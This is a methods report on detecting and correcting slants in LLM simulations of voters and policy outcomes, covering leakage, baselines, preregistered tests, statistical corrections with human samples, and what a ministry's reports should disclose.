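A backtest runs the simulation on a past event and compares the result with what happened. This test can miss a slant if the model's training data includes the outcome, a problem called leakage. For example, a model that usually overestimates how many bills will pass could still correctly predict that a particular bill failed.

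Telling the model to ignore later events fails because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge dates from after a given day, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026). Special training described in *TEMPO* (2026) reduced leakage of later knowledge from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% in tasks on share prices, salaries and court cases. But a ministry that rents a commercial model will rarely be able to retrain it like this, so it should test on events after the model's knowledge cutoff.

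A search tool can reintroduce the leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018, a year before the pandemic. The results still prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, presumably because the search engine's ranking reflected what people later wanted to read about.

The choice of events can also leak information. An official who lists last year's AI bills from memory will mostly recall those that passed or caused controversy, so it is better to draw bills at random from a register of all those introduced. Splitting the list by date may not fully separate old cases from new ones, because lawmakers reintroduce failed bills. Le and colleagues found six policy titles in both their earlier training data and their later test data.

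*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes a check that uses forecasting questions from before and after the cutoff. Forecasts that people made at the time show how hard each set was. In this invented example, lower Brier scores are better:

| | Outcome known before the cutoff | Outcome known after it |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Model | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Model minus humans | −0.06 | +0.02 |

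The model beats the human forecasters only on questions whose answers it could have seen in training. This suggests leakage, but the model may also know more about the background to the earlier events. Comparing questions that fall just before and just after the model's training cutoff reduces this problem. Since a stated cutoff can be inaccurate, officials should also repeat the comparison using cutoff dates a few months earlier and later.

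### Comparison with a simple baseline

A simulation can look accurate on questions that a much simpler method answers just as well. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, July 2026) tested this by giving two Claude models and two of Meta's Llama models the demographic profiles of real survey participants. The models answered 10 questions from a US social survey and 16 from a survey of values in 63 countries, with about 100 participants per question.

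The main baseline was a lookup table. For each participant, it returned the most common answer among other real people with similar traits. On the US questions, the table and the best language model both got 59% of individual answers right, while an ordinary statistical model got 62%. On the international questions, the table got 39% right and the best language model 28%.

The models were much better at reproducing the overall distribution of answers, at least when asked for probabilities, but they greatly exaggerated the differences between groups. Americans' political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. The larger Claude model picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the US comparisons. If the ministry used such a simulation to find the group most opposed to licensing, it might spend its campaign budget on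 the wrong people.

Chen and colleagues asked models for single answers and for probabilities, and the models exaggerated the influence of group membership in both formats. The answer format therefore explains at most part of why some synthetic samples make groups look too different.

The smallest Llama model failed to give valid probabilities for 85% of the international questions. It got 18% of the rest right, or only 3% of all the questions if the failures count as wrong answers. A ministry that drops such failures without disclosing them could report a result based on a small and unusual part of its sample.

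An even simpler baseline is the same model without any profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models with and without profiles on 31 questions and found that profiles brought no clear overall improvement. The study ran each prompt only once, so some of the smaller differences may be random.

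The lookup table uses real answers to the same question, which the ministry won't have because nobody has yet asked the public about the licensing law. Chen and colleagues' result is a good reason not to simulate a survey that already exists, but it doesn't show whether a model can help with a new question.

### Predictions registered in advance

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) tested new questions from an annual survey of residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county. The answers could not have leaked, because Bafna and colleagues publicly registered their predictions, prompts, analysis and criteria for success on 8 July 2026, after the organisers had settled the questions but before anyone had answered them.

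They built 1,271 simulated respondents from people who had taken the 2025 survey, using each person's demographic traits and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that had not been in that survey, and 1,161 real residents answered them later. They tested whether the simulation put the questions in the same order as the real answers did, for example from lowest to highest average answer. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last column compares two random halves of the real respondents, which shows roughly how well any prediction could do.

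| What the questions were ranked by | Simulation and real people | Two halves of the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

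For the average answers, two simple baselines built from the 2025 survey reached correlations of only 0.22 and 0.19, so the simulation added information beyond them. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, which the model might have seen, but the simulation's correlation rose to 0.80 when those ten were excluded.

The simulation clearly failed on ideology, although this was a hard test. Conservatives and liberals differed so little on these local questions that even the two halves of the real sample ranked the gaps quite differently. The ministry should check its own reference outcomes for this problem, since a simulation can't match a result that is mostly noise.

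A good rank correlation doesn't rule out a slant. A simulation that overstated every answer by 11 points would still rank the questions perfectly. Some of the Baltimore predictions were far off. The simulation predicted that 85% of residents would say they walked a few times a week, but only 16% chose that answer. It also predicted that 4% would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but the real figure was 56%. The simulation in Verasight's first study also produced too few "don't know" answers.

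These questions were about housing, transport and neighbourhoods, and the profiles were much richer than most ministries could assemble. But the design would work for AI policy. Whenever a pollster adds a question about AI to a survey, the ministry can register its simulated answer the week before.

### Swapping AI for another technology

To find out whether a model treats AI differently from other technologies, the ministry can write pairs of prompts that differ only in the technology. For example, it can ask simulated voters about a law requiring a licence to train advanced AI systems and, in a separate prompt, about a law requiring a licence to develop gene-edited crops, keeping the penalties, costs, regulator and governing party the same.

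Suppose the ministry writes 60 such pairs, each with a different scenario. On average, simulated support is 6 points higher in the AI version, and the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% interval for the average difference is

6 ± 1.96 × 15 / √60 ≈ 6 ± 3.8, or about 2.2 to 9.8 points

The interval excludes zero, so the model treats AI differently. That difference may be accurate, because real voters may also be keener to license AI than crops. If a survey using the same wording found a real difference of 10 points, the signed error would be 6 − 10 = −4 points, and the model would be understating the difference. If real voters made no distinction, the error would be +6 points. The job-title swap in the study of pro-AI bias could measure this error because salary records supplied the real difference.

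With 1,000 people answering each version, the survey's margin of error on the real difference could be about 4.4 points. Combined with the simulation's margin of 3.8 points, this gives an error of −4 ± 5.8 points, which is compatible with no slant.

A swap also can't detect an error that affects both versions equally. If simulated voters overstate support for every kind of licence by 11 points, the error cancels when one version is subtracted from the other. No comparison technology is neutral, either. People already have opinions about gene-edited crops, for example, and about the existing rules for them. Using several technologies, such as crops, drones and new chemicals, makes the result less likely to reflect something peculiar to one of them.

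### Reversing the policy

Half of the prompts could ask whether parliament should require companies to have a licence to train AI systems, and the other half whether it should let them train without one. Suppose 63% of simulated voters support requiring a licence and 55% support allowing training without one. These add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the simulated public supports both positions.

Real people also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. If a real survey with the same two versions gave a total of 106%, only 12 of the simulation's 18 points above 100% would be the model's error. The reversal test is useful even without a survey, because a total far above 100% is a reason for officials not to trust either figure.

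The same test works for a model acting as an analyst. If it predicts that consumers will gain both when parliament introduces licences and when parliament repeals them, it is probably biased towards whatever the prompt proposes. The "helpful assistants" that supported nearly every European proposal may have had this bias.

### Removing and reordering the options

If simulated companies threaten to move abroad, the ministry should find out how much of this comes from the list of options in its prompt. It can run the same scenarios with "relocate" listed first, with it listed last, with it left out, and with no list. If 30% of companies relocate when the prompt offers the option but only 2% do when it gives no list, most of the result depends on the list, as in PolicyCast's replay of accepted proposals.

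Removing an option from the prompt also shows what the simulated companies would do instead. If the companies that would have relocated now comply, the threat to relocate was weak. If they go to court, the ministry should expect resistance in some form. The test can't show which version of the prompt is realistic, though, because real companies think of some options without prompting and overlook others. Finding out requires a record of what companies did in similar disputes.

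Order can matter even in simple surveys. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options for the US questions, 9.8% of the larger Claude model's answers changed, as did 10.8% of the smaller one's. When they reran the same prompt, only 1.1% and 2.6% changed. Rewriting the profile's list of traits as a sentence changed about 9% of answers. These figures don't show which way the answers moved, so they don't establish a slant. The ministry should also count how many of the changed answers moved towards the option listed first.

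### Changing the adjudicator

A crisis exercise can escalate because of the players or because of the adjudicator. To separate the two, the ministry can save the players' plans from, say, 40 turns and give them to both a model adjudicator and a human one. Readers then mark whether each adjudicator's account made the crisis worse, without knowing who wrote it. Larooij and Törnberg warn about using models as judges, which is a good reason to use human readers.

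Suppose the model escalated in 26 of the 40 turns and the person in 18. Both escalated in 14 turns, only the model in 12, and only the person in 4. If neither was more likely to escalate, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would still occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the ministry would need more turns to be confident that the model escalates more.

Each comparison should cover a single turn, because after that the players respond to different stories and the test no longer isolates the adjudicator's effect. Playing the whole game with each adjudicator is a useful second test, because it shows whether a small slant in every turn leads to a different ending. Neither test shows what would happen in a real crisis, and the same is true of the human comparison groups in wargames.

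### Reruns and false alarms

Rerunning a prompt shows how much the model's answer varies by chance. But even a thousand runs give a precise result for only that prompt, and a different wording might produce a different result. Testing for a slant therefore requires many scenarios and several runs of each.

Treating related runs as independent can produce a false alarm. Suppose the 60 pairs in the swap test were really 12 scenarios, each written in 5 slightly different ways. If the differences within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of pairs is

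60 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 20

The interval then becomes 6 ± 1.96 × 15 / √20, or about −0.6 to 12.6 points. It now includes zero, so the apparent finding disappears even though the data are the same. Chen and colleagues checked for a similar problem by resampling whole participants instead of single answers. Their intervals hardly changed, but few of their participants had answered more than one question.

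False alarms also come from testing many things at once. If the ministry runs independent tests for 20 slants and none exists, the chance that at least one test crosses the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Bafna and colleagues planned five comparisons between groups, so they required a p-value below 0.01 for each. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. When they repeated the analysis on the 12 newer questions, the comparison between Black and White residents had a p-value of 0.024, which is below the usual threshold but above theirs.

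Chen and colleagues used a less strict method called Benjamini–Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, gives each a higher limit than the one before, and accepts every result up to the last one within its limit. The table shows the five smallest p-values from an imagined set of 20 tests, where the other 15 are all above 0.05.

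| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 0.012 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

Without a correction for multiple tests, the ministry would announce five slants. It would announce three with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and one with the stricter Bonferroni correction. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search for problems that officials will test again, while Bonferroni is safer when a single false alarm would have serious consequences. Neither works if officials run 50 tests and report only 20.

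### A second model family

Repeating the tests with another developer's model shows whether a slant is specific to one model. If simulated support for licensing is 11 points too high with one model and 4 points too low with the other, the ministry has learned about those two models but not much about simulations in general.

If models from two families are wrong in the same direction, the cause may be the prompt, the training text or a common post-training method. The Claude and Llama models in Chen and colleagues' benchmark all exaggerated the influence of group membership. The larger Claude model did so more than the smaller one, so switching to a more capable model may not help. Agreement between families doesn't prove that an answer is right, because developers train their models on much of the same text and the models may repeat the same mistake.

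## Correcting, reporting and deciding on use

If the ministry's tests show that support for licensing is 11 points higher among simulated voters than real ones, officials can change the prompt, change the model, or adjust the result. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains that better prompts and extra training may bring simulated answers closer to real ones, but give no guarantee for the next question, while a statistical correction based on real answers does, provided its assumptions hold.

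### Rewording the question

The easiest remedy is to reword the question. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested this on three models, each simulating 5,441 Americans. Nine of the questions, on subjects such as refugees and health insurance, had a socially desirable answer, meaning one that sounds better to others. The gap in the table is 0 if simulated and real people lean equally towards that answer, and positive if the simulated people lean towards it more. A gap of +0.187 on a question with unordered answers means the simulation gave the desirable answer about 19 percentage points too often.

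| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap with the original wording | +0.224 | +0.117 | +0.187 |
| Average size of the gap, ignoring its sign | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| *Change in that size with:* | | | |
| Third-person question and more neutral wording | −0.065 | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Third-person question only | −0.064 | +0.029 | −0.043 |
| Reversed question (six questions only) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
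| Instruction to reason logically | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042 |
| Request for sincerity and promise not to judge | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065 |

Asking "How would this respondent assess…" instead of "Do you favor…" narrowed the gap by about a fifth in two of the three models and widened it in the other. Promising not to judge the answers is a standard technique with human respondents, but it widened GPT-4.1 mini's gap by a third. Chapala and colleagues suggest that a request for sincerity may make the prompt look more like an evaluation, though they didn't test this.

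Most of these changes could be specific to the nine questions. In a further test of the reworded questions in the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, only two of eight clearly improved in all three countries. The desirable answer was also the more left-wing one on every American question, so part of the gap may be political. The ministry could reasonably try the third-person wording, but it would still have to measure the slant afterwards.

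### Adding dated evidence and precedents

Including a poll result and its date in the prompt can correct a model's outdated knowledge, for example about which party now has less confidence in AI regulation. Including precedents can also help, and usually did when models predicted who gains and loses from AI policies.

However, the choice of evidence can introduce a new bias, as the mostly favourable speeches did in the European Parliament simulation. The ministry should date each item, include material from both opponents and supporters, and run the simulation once without the evidence to see how much it changes the result.

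Adding examples of real people's answers to the prompt has also had mixed results. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people judged 36 true and false claims about COVID-19. Including five real respondents in the prompt brought the overall distribution of answers much closer to the real one when the model judged all the claims at once. When it judged them one at a time, the distribution improved only slightly, and the correlation between simulated and real individuals fell from 0.31 to 0.27.

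### Fine-tuning on real answers

Fine-tuning can teach a model how different groups answer surveys. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that training on a large collection of American survey results markedly improved predictions, even for groups and topics outside the training data. The paper does not establish when this approach fails.

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) found less benefit from the same training on two Pew questions, about living standards and the Supreme Court. The fine-tuned models missed the real average answers by 45% and 33%, compared with 48% and 31% for models given only a demographic profile. Two questions can't refute a result based on thousands, but a ministry usually has only one question and can't assume that an average improvement will apply to it.

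The method of fine-tuning also affects accuracy. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 74 of their South Korean participants in two ways. The version that wrote its answers as text correlated at only 0.17 with real individuals, worse than the best prompt without any training. A version with an added component that chose directly among the answer options reached 0.37, the best result in the study, but its accuracy still varied between demographic groups. PolicyCast's small fine-tuned model also beat larger ones, perhaps partly by learning the habits of whoever labelled the data.

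### Mixing models

Averaging several models' estimates helps if some are too high and others too low. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) gives three models' estimates of how warmly Americans felt about the Democratic Party in 2016, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column, added here, shows the average of the three.

| Voters | Real people | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Falcon-40B | Average of the models |
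|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 73.4 | 90.3 | 84.2 | 55.1 | 76.5 |
| Independents | 42.2 | 58.7 | 56.6 | 39.3 | 51.5 |
| Republicans | 21.7 | 19.0 | 33.0 | 24.7 | 25.6 |

The average misses by 5.4 points per group, while the best single model misses by 8.1. Most of the gain comes from Democrats, because two models made them too warm and one made them far too cold. For independents, two large errors in the same direction outweighed a small one, so the average is worse than Falcon alone.

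Mixing models can't remove a bias that they all share, such as the tendency to overestimate AI salaries. An average can also hide a disagreement that officials should know about. If opposition to licensing is strongest among the young in one model and among the old in another, the average may show no difference by age. Tigre and Souto recommend treating such a reversal as a reason to stop.

### Correcting with a human sample

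The last remedy leaves the model's answers as they are and measures their error on real people. Statisticians call one version of it prediction-powered inference. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of, say, 200 adults and ask them about the law.
2. Have the model answer the same question for each of those 200 people, using the same kind of profile as in the main simulation.
3. Subtract each synthetic answer from the matching human answer, and average the gaps.
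4. Add the average gap to the synthetic average for the whole population.

Suppose 54% of the 200 people support licensing and the model predicted 65% for them, so the average gap is −11 points. For the whole population the model predicts 62%. The corrected estimate is

62% + (−11) = 51%

This is 3 points below the human sample's figure of 54%. The model predicted 65% support among these 200 people and 62% in the population, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many people of the kinds that favour licensing. The correction adjusts for this imbalance.

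The margin of error depends on how much the gaps vary from person to person. If their standard deviation is 50 points, the margin is

1.96 × 50 / √200 ≈ 7 points

This assumes many thousands of synthetic respondents, so their sampling error hardly matters. The human sample alone also has a margin of about 7 points, so the synthetic voters add no precision in this example. Whether they add any depends on how many individuals' answers the model predicts correctly. The table keeps the average gap at −11 points.

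| Correct predictions, out of 200 | Standard deviation of the gaps | Margin of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 178 | 31 points | ±4.3 points |
| 148 | 50 points | ±6.9 points |
| 120 | 62 points | ±8.6 points |

In the last row, the ministry would do better to ignore the model. A refinement called power tuning prevents this by giving the model's answers a weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

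estimate = human average + λ × (synthetic average for everyone − synthetic average for the 200)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, 54 + (62 − 65) = 51, and setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary survey estimate. The best value depends on how closely the synthetic answers follow the human ones. If their correlation is r and the synthetic sample is very large, the best λ makes 200 people as informative as 200 / (1 − r²). The digital twins built from 500 answers per person had an average correlation of 0.20 with their human counterparts. At that correlation, 200 respondents would be as informative as about 208.

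Krsteski and colleagues' tests fit this calculation. They used 100 human answers to each of three questions and simulated the rest in four ways. The average errors were 35–86% of the true value without correction and 3–5% after correction with power tuning. But the tuned estimates were on average only 1–7% more precise than the human answers alone, and 14% at best, so almost all of the improvement over the raw simulation came from asking real people. Without tuning, the corrected estimates were less precise than the human answers alone.

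A small human sample can make an accurate simulation less accurate. In Choi and colleagues' study, one set-up produced an average rating of 2.02 for the false claims, close to the real 2.04. Correcting that average with the 74 people's responses moved it to 2.11, because the sample's random error was larger than the simulation's error.

Officials also can't use the same people for fine-tuning and correction. If the model has memorised their answers, there will be almost no gap between its answers and theirs, and the correction will do nothing. With 1,000 human answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. For a ministry with several questions, *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes predicting which will be hardest to correct and dividing the human sample accordingly.

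### When the correction fails

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the method works only if the human sample and the synthetic respondents represent the same population. Suppose the ministry recruits its 200 people through a technology newsletter. These readers like licensing nearly as much as the model predicts, so the average gap is −3 points instead of −11. The corrected estimate is then 59%, although real support is 51%. The margin of error is still about 7 points, because it covers only random error and not the bias from recruitment.

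Random invitations don't fully solve this, because people choose whether to reply. Tigre and Souto tested this by hiding some of a survey's real answers and trying to recover the average with a more elaborate correction. When the chance of a missing answer depended only on recorded traits, such as age, the error was at most 0.03 points on a 100-point scale. When it depended on the answer itself, the error was over 5 points, and the 95% interval almost never contained the true average. Something similar could happen if opponents of licensing were more eager to reply than supporters.

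Correcting the national figure can also make the figures for some groups less accurate. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the diet survey, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. If simulated support for licensing is 25 points too high among Republicans and about right among Democrats, subtracting 11 points from both leaves it 14 points too high among Republicans and about 11 points too low among Democrats.

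A new policy is the hardest case because nobody has been surveyed about it yet, so the model's error can't be measured. The ministry might use the error from an older question about regulating AI, but errors in Verasight's tests ranged from about 2 to 33 points depending on the question. If the model overstates support for AI regulation in general by 11 points but understates support for licensing by 6, subtracting those 11 points changes the error on licensing from −6 to −17. It is safer to ask a random sample about licensing as one of several hypothetical policies, without revealing that a draft exists. Even then, the correction reflects opinion before any party or company has campaigned on the law.

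### Trust, correct or walk away

In September 2026, Tigre and Souto proposed a procedure for deciding what to do with a synthetic panel. They designed it for market research, but it applies just as well to voters. It distinguishes errors in the panel's mix of people from errors in the answers attributed to them. Reweighting can fix only the first kind.

The ministry starts with the checks that take the fewest resources. It first checks whether the synthetic profiles cover the target population. If reweighting 10,000 profiles to match the population leaves an effective sample size below 100, the ministry abandons the simulation. Next, it has several models answer the same questions and compares how they rank the groups. It also abandons the simulation if the rank correlation between any two models is below 0.5.

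The third check requires answers from real people. For each group, the ministry calculates a slope showing how much human answers rise, on average, when the synthetic answers rise by one point. A slope of 1 is ideal, and Tigre and Souto accept 0.5 to 1.5. In their invented example, a company tests a cleaning product on 200 customers. It would trust the synthetic answers for young urban women (slope 1.12), correct them for suburban men aged 35–44 (0.73), and discard them for rural women over 55 (0.48), relying on the human survey instead.

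"Correct" has the strictest requirements. The company must have a list of everyone it invited, with each person's traits and the model's prediction for them, and must know who replied. It must also argue convincingly that, among people with the same recorded data, those who replied and those who didn't would give similar answers. Under the framework, correction is unavailable without all of this, although a properly designed random survey can still be used on its own.

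Judging a simulation trustworthy requires human data, and the judgment applies only to the kind of question, model version, prompt, population and time tested. For example, Tigre and Souto's analysis of one set of digital twins found that the twins' answers about buying groceries had a correlation of 0.86 with people's real answers, but the correlation was only about 0.39 on a reasoning puzzle that tests for the conjunction fallacy.

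The thresholds deserve less confidence than the order of the checks. Tigre and Souto call them working defaults and apply them inconsistently. They abandoned the simulation of the rural women at a slope of 0.48, but chose to correct the one of high-income grocery shoppers at slopes of 0.21 to 0.28. Like a rank correlation, the slope also misses an error that is the same for everyone, such as 11 points of extra support, so officials should also check the average signed error in each group.

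*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a similar requirement that covers this gap. Before using the model's estimates, researchers must show that the estimates differ from human results by less than a margin fixed in advance. If no one has yet surveyed the public about the licensing law, neither procedure allows the ministry to use the simulation to estimate support.

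### The dispute over use in policy

Researchers disagree about whether governments should use these simulations, and on what terms. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for simulations that generate data researchers can use as if it came from human subjects, which would remove much of the cost and delay of studying people. They treat a lack of diversity and other biases as problems that researchers can work on. Their argument is mainly about what researchers could build, and they discuss separately whether anyone should build it.

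Hullman and colleagues review two large comparisons, covering 156 and 70 experiments, in which the effects that models predicted correlated with the real ones at roughly 0.5 to 0.85, though the models overestimated the size of the effects. In the larger comparison, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects that human studies had found, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where human studies had found none. A ministry that used a model to test ten slogans for its law might therefore wrongly conclude that nearly all of them work.

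In a paper first released in June 2025, Wu and colleagues argue that training rewards common expressions over rare ones, so simulated people cluster around an "average persona". This matters most when the outcome depends on a minority, as when a few determined opponents start a protest that others join. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, 14 compared the simulation with human data. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and most of those found that the simulated people varied too little. Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should use such simulations mainly to generate hypotheses and, when the spread is too small, should claim only broad patterns in group behaviour. Under this advice, the ministry could suggest that opposition might grow once inspections begin, but couldn't say that 30% of small firms will object.

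Luo and colleagues, writing in April 2026, are concerned with power as well as accuracy. A government could use an accurate simulation of immigrants' behaviour to design better services, or to find the most effective way to drive immigrants out. If a simulation is inaccurate, it can still gain authority by entering the official record, where later models may treat it as a baseline. When a decision goes wrong, the developer, the ministry and the minister can each blame the others. Luo and colleagues therefore set three preconditions. Governments should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, simulate people without their participation, or use simulations unless someone is accountable. Participation means helping to choose the scenarios and outcomes, and the body that commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

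The three positions overlap more than they seem to. Anthis and colleagues argue about a research method, while Luo and colleagues argue about decisions that affect people who never agreed to the experiment. A ministry could accept that the method is promising and still refuse to base a law on it. The positions differ mainly on how far a model's success on questions with known answers justifies using it on questions without them. Hullman and colleagues make what seems a decisive argument, that only human data on the new question can rule out a slant, however well the model matched people before.

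The preconditions would remove most of the method's advantage in speed and secrecy, though. If a ministry has to involve small AI firms and affected workers in designing the simulation, it could often just ask them what they think of the law. Involving them is probably still worthwhile for a decision that could close someone's business, but it seems excessive for an internal brainstorming session.

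Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion, though it does use AI for tasks such as sorting written answers into categories.

### What a report should disclose

Luo and colleagues want developers to publish a report on each simulation and to update it as people use it. It should explain who built the simulation and whom they consulted, how they validated it and why that was enough, who should interpret the results, and how earlier uses turned out. Deane promises that Pew will describe any meaningful use of AI in a study's methodology section. For the ministry's simulation, a reader would need:

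- the names of those who commissioned, paid for and checked the simulation
- the model's version and knowledge cutoff, and the dates of the runs
- the full prompts, including profiles, lists of options and background evidence
- the number of scenarios and runs, and how many answers officials discarded
- all tests for slants, including failed ones, with signed errors for each group in the report
- how the ministry recruited its human sample, how many people declined, and the results before and after correction
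- the decisions that the simulation influenced

The most important facts should appear next to the headline number, since people will quote the number without the appendix. For example, a report could say, "The model predicted 62% support. After correction with a random sample of 200 adults, the estimate is 51%, plus or minus 7 points. We have not tested the figures for individual parties."

### Uses that survive a known slant

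A bias does less damage when officials can check each result separately, or when they only need to compare two results that it affects equally. In the table, the ministry's simulation is assumed to be too favourable to licensing by 11 points on average.

| Use | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Listing possible objections to the law | Yes, because officials can judge each objection on its merits |
| Finding confusing wording in a draft survey | Yes, because a person can reread the question |
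| Rehearsing the response to a lawsuit | Yes, if nobody treats the lawsuit as a forecast |
| Choosing which of ten descriptions of the law to test on people | Partly, if the slant is similar for all ten |
| Finding the group most opposed to the law | No, because the slant may differ between groups |
| Estimating support | No, unless a human sample corrects it |

If the model invents a foolish objection, officials lose a few minutes. The greater danger is that it misses a real one, since Verasight found that synthetic respondents can overlook even widely shared concerns. The ministry can ask for objections from one actor at a time, use several models, and then show the list to a few real companies and campaigners. But it shouldn't report how often an objection appears in the models' answers as the share of people who hold it.

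Even the corrected estimate of support may be too imprecise for the minister's decision. At 51% plus or minus 7 points, support could be anywhere from 44% to 58%, so the minister can't tell whether a majority supports the law. If the gaps still had a standard deviation of 50 points, the ministry would need about 2,400 human respondents to reduce the margin to 2 points, no matter how many synthetic voters it added.
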